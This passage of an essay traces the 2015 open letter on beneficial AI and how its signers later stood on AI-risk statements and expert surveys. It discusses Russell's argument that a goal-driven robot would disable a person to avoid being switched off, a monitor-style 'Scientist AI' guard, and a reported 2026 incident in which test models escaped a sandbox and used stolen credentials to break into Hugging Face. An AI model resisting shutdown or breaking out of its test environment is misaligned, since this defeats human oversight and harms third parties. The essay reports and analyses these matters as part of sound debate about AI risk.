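Tilli connected her name with the risk of extinction more openly than any other signer. In the part of her essay that Afflictor reproduced, she called extinction "only the most radical" of the risks from artificial general intelligence and listed mass unemployment, extreme inequality and an unbalanced distribution of global power as less drastic ones. Her claim about unemployment relied on a study by two Oxford colleagues, one of whom, Michael Osborne, had also signed the letter.

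Tilli thought that people who dismissed the danger were wrong to conclude that such AI posed no risk just because they expected it not to arrive soon. She and others she knew considered artificial general intelligence a real possibility within 100 years. She admitted that the worries might turn out to be only a precaution, but called the assumption that nothing bad would happen "negligent wishful thinking". With a horizon of a century, she was not obviously predicting an earlier arrival than LeCun, but she drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty.

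Andrew Davison, the specialist in robot vision, wrote on an undated web page quoted by Slate Star Codex that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might arrive within perhaps 20 to 30 years. He added that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", and he knew that this was a risky position to take among scientists. The publisher's description of Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*, due out in August 2015, called the singularity both an existential threat and an existential opportunity, though those may not be his own words.

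When Musk spoke about his donation in January, he said of some possible outcomes that "it's not clear whether we'd be able to recover". Selman, who also signed the letter, was telling reporters at the time that this was not much of a worry.

### Whether the letter said too little

Popular Science's writer was tired of articles about killer robots and called the letter "bloodless" as a compliment. But the same quality can count against the letter, because if both Selman and Yudkowsky could sign it, it is fair to ask whether signing meant anything.

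The letter had some content, because several kinds of people had grounds to refuse to sign it. Rodney Brooks thought that worrying about malevolent AI was a waste of time. He might have accepted research on reliable robots, but he would have had trouble with much of the attached document. Researchers who considered their methods neutral tools could object to the proposed expansion of the field. Someone who wanted to stop AI altogether could hardly endorse a text that describes its benefits as huge and assumes that systems will become more capable.

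In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, accused the promoters of beneficial AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia" that would hold back innovation. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the charge of being AI detractors "rather bizarre". The Future of Life Institute described a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. It said the best way to win was to develop that wisdom faster by supporting safety research, without impeding the technology.

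So the letter did take a position, but only on research. The objection is right that it is nearly worthless as evidence of how much danger the signers saw.

The organisers answered that the letter's whole purpose was agreement on research. According to Bass and Clark, Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a significant existential risk and people like Etzioni, who felt that the press was treating their field unfairly. A stronger letter would probably have failed to do this. If it had mentioned extinction, FLI might have kept Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk, whose views were already well known, but lost Selman, Etzioni and Walsh.

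Tegmark's approach made sense in early 2015, when some researchers still saw the subject as an insult to their field. It also tempted FLI to claim slightly more agreement than it had. After *Science Friday*, Galef welcomed that the public conversation was moving past the question "Are these concerns legitimate?" to how people should handle them. Horvitz had agreed that the concerns deserved attention. But for signers like Selman and George, the legitimate concerns were mostly about privacy, reliability and bad publicity, and they still doubted the one about superintelligence.

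The disagreement became public again in 2016, when Etzioni published a survey of AI researchers to argue that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply Russell co-wrote in MIT Technology Review, argued that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the influence of Bostrom's book. Nothing in the letter contradicts either article, so neither signer needed to withdraw his name.

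## Where the signers stood in later years, 2017 to 2026

Between July 2015 and July 2026, signers of the January letter could sign or decline at least six more public statements about AI. Each was more specific than the letter, so their signature lists are usually better evidence of what a person believed.

### What the later statements asked for

The six are easiest to compare by how much they would have changed in practice. The mildest was the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, whose signers declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no law, deadline or budget. The organiser, a San Francisco non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, explains in *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice such worries, and that it wanted everyone to see how many experts shared them. The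 signers still made a strong claim, since FLI had kept the word "extinction" out of its 2015 text.

Signers of the Asilomar Principles accepted 23 guidelines for AI, including one that rival teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The Future of Life Institute says it surveyed everyone at its January 2017 conference and kept only principles that at least 90 percent of them supported, a rule that favoured careful wording. Principle 21 of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", but only in proportion to "their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so someone who thought the probability was practically zero could accept the principle and conclude that almost nothing needed doing.

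In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). "Automated" refers to AI systems that design their own successors. The signers wanted the world to be able to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had argued against FLI's much stronger 2025 statement (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*), signed this one as an employee of OpenAI.

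The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute's website lists 34,378 signatures, about three times as many as for the January letter. A ban would have greatly restricted armies but required no sacrifice from most of the signers, who wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons. Two years later, 116 heads of companies and other experts wrote to the United Nations on the same subject. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN*, their letter stopped short of asking for an outright ban.

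In its pause letter of March 2023, FLI asked AI developers to halt for six months the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. This was the first time FLI had asked developers to stop work they were already doing. None of the leading laboratories paused. FLI acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some signers did not agree with the letter "a hundred percent".

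The Statement on Superintelligence went furthest. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports developing it. News agencies reported the launch on 22 October 2025, though FLI's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, and the campaign group PauseAI later put the number above 110,000.

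Russell, who signed, described the 2025 demand in milder terms than the text uses. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text uses the word "prohibition". A rule against selling a drug until trials have shown it to be safe is also a prohibition, though few people would call it a ban on medicine, and Russell seems to have had something similar in mind.

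### Which of the 2015 signers joined them

The table follows 16 signers of the January letter through five of the later statements, ordered from mildest (left) to most demanding (right). It leaves out the Asilomar Principles because agreement with them does little to distinguish people's views. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI laboratories and LeCun all agreed to them.

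| 2015 signer | AI Risk (2023) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) | Weapons (2015) | Pause (2023) | Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | yes | n/a | yes | yes | yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | n/a | – | yes | yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | yes | n/a | yes | no | yes |
| Steve Wozniak | – | n/a | yes | yes | yes |
| Elon Musk | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Shane Legg | yes | yes | – | – | – |
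| Ilya Sutskever | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Demis Hassabis | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman | yes | – | yes | – | no |
| Eric Horvitz | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Peter Norvig | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Oren Etzioni | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Tom Dietterich | – | n/a | – | no | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | – | n/a | – | no | – |
| Yann LeCun | no | – | yes | no | – |
| Jensen Huang | no | – | – | – | – |

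"Yes" means the person is among the leading names on the list, or a news report places them there. "No" means the person or a reporter said they had not signed. A dash means only that there is no good evidence either way, since the lists have hundreds or thousands of names and the well-known selections from them omit most signers. *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to staff of AI companies, so professors and campaigners are marked "n/a".

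Even people who declined to sign the pause letter may not have opposed it. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had not signed because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left Google. Others did not sign because they were never asked, missed the email or disliked one sentence.

News reports can also name people who did not sign. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* includes Musk among the signers of the Statement on AI Risk and calls Huang a notable absentee. TechRadar is probably wrong about Musk, because he is not among the 50 names at the top of the organiser's list, where someone so famous would almost certainly appear.

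Most names in the weapons column come from the selection of signers in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, and Suleyman's comes from ITPro. It is the only column in which LeCun and Etzioni join Russell and Musk. The signers opposed letting armies use machines that choose whom to kill, even though they disagreed among themselves about whether machines would one day threaten humanity. Tegmark announced at the time that fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations had also signed.

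The Statement on AI Risk drew a different group. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* noted that Russell and Norvig, who wrote AI's standard textbook, had both signed, along with the heads of leading laboratories. Horvitz's signature is more surprising, because in 2015 he and Dietterich had written that five other problems mattered more than superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, but in 2015 he had not put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, as the statement does.

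None of the four people in the rightmost column was running a company that builds large AI models. The signers who did run such companies were willing to say that AI might cause extinction, and Legg and Sutskever were also willing to ask for tools that might slow AI down. Euronews noted in 2025 that Suleyman was missing from the list, although he had recently said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be inventing it" until somebody proves it safe, which is very nearly what the statement calls for.

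Several less famous signers also signed a statement on AI in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the statement's list of signers that a GitHub user saved on the first day, includes Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár and Tom Schaul, all by then at Google. Krakovna and Kramár had belonged to FLI in 2015. The copy has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous by choice. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. Google had more signers than any other company on the printed list of 2015, when Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet exist. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that both companies later backed the 2026 statement as companies. No company had done that for the January 2015 letter.

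In April 2023, days after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI, including Horvitz, published a separate letter. They warned of AI's risks, praised its benefits and asked for cooperation, but did not call for a halt. Dietterich said publicly that he had not signed the pause letter and complained about its scary rhetoric and weak proposals. The people who had given FLI most of its standing in the profession in 2015 were mostly unwilling to support a stronger demand.

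### Hinton and Bengio

In 2015 Hinton told the New Yorker that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton gave his reasons to MIT Technology Review the same week. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet a model such as GPT-4 held far more facts than any one person knows. He concluded that the way artificial networks learn might be better than the brain's. For decades he had assumed the opposite and had hoped to improve the networks by making them more like brains.

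His other reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a network, let each read something different, and then combine the changes to their connections so that every copy has learned everything. Brains cannot do this because no two are wired alike, so when one person learns physics, everybody else still has to study it.

Both points concern how capable machines may become, not whether they would pursue anything harmful. For that, Hinton relies on the older argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain control. In December 2024 he told the BBC that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. He offered no calculation, and the figure is best read as his judgment that the danger is neither negligible nor certain.

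PauseAI quotes Hinton as saying at a May 2023 conference that he now takes the existential risk seriously, and that for anyone who does, halting further development might be "quite sensible". He immediately added that it was naive to think this would happen, and he told reporters at the time that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would carry on. In his Nobel Prize speech the next year, he criticised companies for chasing "short-term profits", according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In October 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition. He may have become more hopeful about an international agreement, or he may have decided that a demand is worth making even if it will probably fail.

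In August 2025 Hinton also presented a proposal of his own at a conference in Las Vegas. He said that people could not expect to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves, so they should try to build machines with something like maternal instincts. He compared this to the way a baby controls its mother because she cares about it. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

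Bengio, who in early 2015 had complained about fear-mongering, signed the pause letter in March 2023. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, from decades or even centuries to a few years or a few decades. ChatGPT had surprised him. His earlier calm had depended on the longer estimates. If the danger is a century away, there is time to study it, and a researcher can reasonably leave that work to others.

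He has also written about why he had not worried sooner, although he had known the arguments for years. He suggested that researchers like to feel good about their work, which makes it hard to face the chance that it will do harm. This explanation is psychologically plausible, but it cannot settle who is right, because a sceptic could just as easily say that frightened people find it hard to calm down.

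In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI". This system would only try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, whereas most companies want agents, which pursue goals in the world. An engineer could use the system to guard an agent by having it estimate the probability that each action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is above some limit. The guard would have no task to finish, so in principle nothing should lead it to resist being switched off.

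The plan works only if a system clever enough to foresee an agent's tricks can be built without goals of its own, which nobody has shown. Companies would also have to accept a guard that will sometimes stop a profitable agent from working. According to The Decoder, Bengio held in 2025 that new systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or misuse, which is a much higher standard than the 2015 letter's "robust and beneficial".

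### LeCun's case against the danger

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He was the only one of the three not to sign the Statement on AI Risk, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out.

He defended his position most carefully in September and October 2019. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people want to dominate each other because they evolved to, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Russell and Bengio, among others, then debated this with him on Facebook, so three signers of the 2015 letter were arguing over a point that had been left out of its text.

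Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The coffee is worth 1, and there is a probability *q* that a person will switch the robot off before it gets there. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *q* if it does nothing, and 1 if it can disable the person without losing any reward. It will therefore disable the person whenever *q* is more than zero, even with no hatred or survival instinct.

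LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal with no safeguards. Designers would add a penalty for hurting people. If the penalty is *c*, disabling the person yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is larger than *q*. He expected engineers to correct objectives as they went along, much as governments amend laws to restrain companies.

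This solves the coffee robot problem. Whether it solves the general problem depends on whether testing would let designers find and correct missing penalties in time, which signers had already disagreed about in 2015 and 2016. LeCun thought it would, because weak systems come before strong ones and reveal the mistakes. Russell thought a sufficiently capable machine might prevent the correction.

LeCun later put more emphasis on the limits of current AI. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." and that the best systems were less clever than a house cat. He argued that language models learn from text and do not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it.

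The comparison with cats is harder to defend after the events of July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment, found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials to do it. The models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and breaking into another company served that purpose, which is very close to what Russell's argument predicts. LeCun's argument about engineering holds up slightly better, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safety refusals for the test, as Notebookcheck reports, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it.

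### Yudkowsky's refusal

Yudkowsky had compromised in 2015 but declined to in 2023. In a Time essay published a week after the pause letter's date, he wrote that he had refrained from signing because the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He said he respected the people who had signed, and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing.

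He thought that if anybody built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe might take half as long. He also doubted that researchers could learn from their mistakes as they do in other fields, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone. He therefore thought a six-month pause was far too short, and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments tracking the chips and prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

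Yudkowsky objected to more than the length of the pause. The 2015 signers had said that useful research could start immediately, and his institute, MIRI, was doing some of it at the time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected such research to succeed in time and would focus on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had also signed the 2015 letter, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

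Soares, by contrast, signed the 2025 statement. According to the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, he said he would have written it differently but backed it to avoid the "narcissism of small differences". The statement was also closer to MIRI's position than the pause letter had been, since it sets no date on which development may resume.

### Musk and the founders of DeepMind

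Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sutskever and others in December 2015, eleven months after the letter, and left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023 he registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. FLI's pause letter, dated 22 March, has his name near the top.

The timing made people suspect that Musk wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. The suspicion is fair, but he had been warning about AI since 2014, when he had no AI company to protect. At the public launch of xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would try to build it well. He had said in April that an AI designed to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This is not very comforting, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists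 do with mice.

By July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4, he sounded more resigned. He said he thought AI would probably turn out well for humanity, but that even if it did not, he would like to be alive to see it.

Hassabis still runs DeepMind, now merged with Google's other main AI laboratory, and is responsible for Google's Gemini models. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if it had been up to him, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer while researchers used it for problems such as curing cancer. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. Nolan and Notebookcheck do not list him among the senior people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although his co-founder Legg did sign. What Hassabis said at Davos was at least as strong as what the signers asked for.

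Suleyman left DeepMind and later started Inflection AI, then joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. In November 2025, weeks after Euronews quoted him as saying that superintelligence should not be invented until it was proved safe, he announced a Microsoft team to work on what he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant powerful systems with limited purposes, such as medical diagnosis, that stay under human control. Whether this contradicts his earlier remark depends on whether Microsoft would wait for proof of safety, and on who would judge that proof.

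Sutskever went furthest in combining the two positions. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared product is superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio want prohibited until it is safe. He gave CyberGym and ExploitGym as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Notebookcheck, these test whether an AI can find and exploit real flaws in software, and OpenAI's models had escaped from this kind of testing.

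### Huang's recent remarks

Five days before that statement appeared, Huang gave the news site Axios an hour-long interview. He said in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He thought it more dangerous to frighten workers and companies away from using AI. He asked politicians to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and suggested that some companies were using safety arguments to get rules that suited them.

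Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration, and Boak (2026), in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, reports his remark that the president "calls me in the middle of the night". Huang also has a very large commercial interest in the question, since a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. If his rivals' warnings are suspect because they might profit from regulation, his own financial interest makes his reassurance suspect too, though such motives don't make either side wrong.

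His argument that governments should not restrict AI over scenarios that have not happened works well for a harm that would begin small, such as job losses, because governments could watch for it and react, but it does not work for a harm that would happen all at once.

Nvidia also signed a letter that month, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, according to Willison. The signers defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and made their own safety argument, though not about extinction. They said that relying on a few closed models is unsafe because companies can be breached and outsiders cannot inspect the systems.

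Huang does not appear to have changed his mind. He did not publicly explain his signature in 2015, and the text he signed did not mention the end of humanity.

### Whether anyone broke the 2015 letter

Few signers have discussed the January letter much since. Tegmark did in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, where he treated the Puerto Rico conference as the moment when AI safety became a respectable subject. He had organised the conference, so he had reason to view it favourably. No prominent critic has seriously accused a signer of breaking the letter, probably because it commits signers to very little.

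In 2025, Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak called for a prohibition on superintelligence only, to last until certain conditions are met. This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 letter, in which they praised AI's benefits and assumed that systems would become more capable. They could still want better translation software and cancer research.

Critics have a stronger case against the signers who built frontier AI. The Decoder reports that LeCun called it "intellectually dishonest" for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to warn of disaster while building the technology. Amodei did not sign either published list in 2015, but the same criticism would apply to Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Musk, who are helping to build something that might kill everyone if they believe what they signed in 2023.

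The signers wrote in 2015 that AI systems must do what we want them to do, and Musk gave $10 million that year to prevent AI from behaving in ways that nobody intended. A critic could hold him to that text by pointing to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI had to apologise. Days later, researchers at other laboratories, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI, criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its competitors usually publish.

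Hassabis's later position is harder to reconcile with the other 2015 letter he signed, in which he asked for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, who had also signed the January letter. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. This did not strictly contradict the ban, since dropping the promise is not the same as building such a weapon. But the signers of the weapons letter had warned above all against a military AI arms race, and competition with other countries is the usual reason for joining one.

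The builders answer that the January signers wanted more safety research and never asked for less AI. Their companies do pay for that research. Krakovna and Kramár, who came from FLI, have spent years on it at Google, and they could not study the most advanced models from outside. The builders add that stopping on their own would achieve nothing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two laboratories can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, a laboratory gains 1 by racing, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. An agreement would help only if each could check that the other was keeping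 it, which is why the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to verify a slowdown. Nolan reports that experts outside the companies also say no laboratory can credibly slow down alone.

That is a good defence of a company that would stop if the others did. Hassabis has said he would, and Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, according to Axios. An outsider cannot easily tell such a company from one that only says it would stop, because both behave the same way until an agreement exists.

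Yudkowsky would reject the numbers because the dilemma only holds if a laboratory gains something by racing alone. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, the laboratory gains nothing and has no reason to race, whether or not its rivals stop. Most of the signers who run laboratories evidently think the danger is real but that they have a good chance of avoiding it. The January letter is consistent with that view because it gave no estimate of the danger.

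## What the list can and cannot show about expert opinion

Within months of the letter's release, people were citing its signatures in arguments about what AI researchers believed. In May 2015, Scott Alexander published a list on his blog, Slate Star Codex, of eminent researchers who contradicted the claim that real experts were not worried. In the entry on Shane Legg, he mentioned that all three founders of DeepMind had signed FLI's "petition on AI risks".

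That is a loose description of a text that doesn't contain the word "risk", but Alexander did not rely on it heavily. He included Legg because of his dissertation and an interview in which Legg predicted human-level AI for the mid-2020s. He did not profile Hassabis or Suleyman and cited only their signatures and their demand for an ethics board.

Alexander also thought the two camps were closer than they looked. He said sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and did not want anyone to panic or ban AI research, but they put these points in opposite orders. On 24 May Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, passed this on to FLI's readers and concluded that AI researchers "agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". This describes the letter's signers quite well, but it goes too far as a statement about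 AI researchers in general, because it rests on Alexander's ten worried researchers and a few often-quoted sceptics. People at MIRI and FLI had also helped Alexander with his post.

The signatures came up again in December, in a dispute with Robert Atkinson of ITIF, the think tank that mocked AI "alarmists" with its Luddite award. Russell and Tegmark responded to being called "AI detractors" by saying that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the January one and the July letter against autonomous weapons. The claim of "thousands" rests mostly on the weapons letter, which over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by then. Nobody had counted the researchers on the January list, and signing a letter against autonomous weapons does not imply support for research on long-term safety.

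Atkinson also argued that such research was unnecessary, since superhuman AI was "a long, long way off", and that the research might cost the field funding. Russell and Tegmark cited surveys in which AI researchers' predictions of when it would arrive ranged from never to not very far off. They also pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including a billion dollars for OpenAI.

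The January list is enough to refute the claim that the people promoting AI safety are enemies of AI, because the president of the AAAI and the founders of DeepMind signed it. It doesn't matter how typical they are. A signature alone doesn't refute the claim that no real AI researcher worries about superintelligence, since Bart Selman signed too and was not very worried. Legg is a counterexample to that claim because of what he wrote elsewhere. But these counterexamples don't show what most AI researchers thought, and the list is a poor source for that.

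### Why the number of signers does not show how many researchers were worried

Suppose a field has *N* researchers and a share *w* of them are seriously worried about AI. A share *a* of the worried researchers sign a letter, and so does a share *b* of the others. The number of signers, *S*, is then

*S* = *N* × [*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*]

An outsider who wants to know *w* can see only *S*, and very different fields can produce the same *S*. The figures in this table are invented.

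| | Mostly unworried field | Evenly divided field |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who sign | 60% | 20% |
| Other researchers | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who sign | 10% | 10% |
| Total signers | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The January letter makes this worse because FLI worded it mildly so that both worried and unworried researchers could sign. If the two groups are equally willing to sign, *a* equals *b*, the formula reduces to *S* = *N* × *a*, and *w* disappears. Even a complete and perfectly checked list would then contain no information about how many researchers were worried. A more demanding letter should be more informative, because fewer unworried people will sign it.

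*N* is unknown here too. There was no register of AI researchers in 2015, and FLI does not seem to have reported how many people it asked to sign or how many refused. A missing name may have little to do with disagreement, as Hinton's absence from the pause letter showed.

People who choose to take part in something can differ a great deal from people who are sent a questionnaire. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how likely the audience at a Harvard event thought AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with AI researchers' answers to a similar question in 2023. Before the event, the median audience member chose the band from 40 to 60 percent, while the median researcher had said 5 percent. Self-selection probably does not explain the whole gap, because the audience was a different kind of group,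 the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced a lot in the two or more years between the surveys. Still, using that audience to estimate AI researchers' views would have given a figure about ten times too high.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who had signed the letter, tried asking the experts directly. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it had a single question, which quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it.

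Eighty Fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None of them expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and 25 percent chose "never". In September Etzioni published the results in an article whose subtitle said that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 percent of the replies as supporting his view.

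Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, although he was one of the people in the field best known for worrying about AI. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought researchers in his own surveys had given too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could equally well have said that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

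Dafoe and Russell had better data on expert opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that several groups of experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. Dafoe and Russell used the replies from the 100 most cited AI researchers Bostrom had approached, and more than half of those who replied put that chance at 15 percent or higher. One weakness of the survey, which Alexander had pointed out in 2015, is that people who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer it.

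Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. Alexander had already noticed that views on timing did not separate the camps, because Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI both expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in Müller and Bostrom's survey did. Etzioni's poll therefore had much the same fault as the letter. Yann LeCun and Russell could both have ticked "more than 25 years", just as they could both sign the letter.

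The poll went to a known number of people, so readers can work out how wrong its result could be. Of the 193 Fellows polled, 20 said "never" and 113 did not reply. If none of those 113 agreed, the true share is 10 percent, and if all of them did, it is 69 percent. That range is wide, but readers cannot calculate any range for the January letter.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He was glad everyone agreed that the risk should be judged by data, and maintained that his article had offered data nobody else had. He did not explain why a question about dates was a good measure of danger.

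### The surveys led by Katja Grace

Katja Grace, who also signed in 2015, as a member of MIRI's staff, leads AI Impacts, the research project behind the longest-running attempt to ask AI researchers about the danger itself. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For the first survey, her team contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 answered, about 22 percent. In a later post, Slate Star Codex judged that survey to be a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion.

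The next survey, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 5 percent as the median probability that advanced AI will have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. The median was also 5 percent in 2016. For a similar question in a separate study of researchers, the figure was 2 percent.

In October 2023 the team drew on six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 researchers responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) called it the largest survey of its kind. The median was again 5 percent, or 10 percent for one version of the question. AI Impacts noted in a summary that between a third and a half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent. For the version that the Harvard study later adapted, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three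 times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

The most recent results, from the 2024 survey, appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A median of 5 percent fits neither side of the 2015 argument. The typical researcher evidently thought that AI would probably not end in catastrophe, as Selman and Etzioni repeatedly told reporters. But 5 percent is 1 in 20, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aircraft. The 2016 survey is the most relevant to the letter because Grace's team carried it out only a year or so after most of the signatures came in. It suggests that most AI researchers did not expect disaster, whatever the signatures were taken to mean, but that physicists and entrepreneurs were not alone in giving it a real chance.

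The 2023 answers also help explain how so many people could sign the same text. Of the respondents, 68 percent thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Someone with such mixed expectations would have found little to object to in a letter that mentions both huge benefits and pitfalls.

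Surveys have problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented and that small changes in wording can change the answers enormously. Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median dates were more than 69 years apart. It seems unlikely that both groups were accurately reporting settled opinions.

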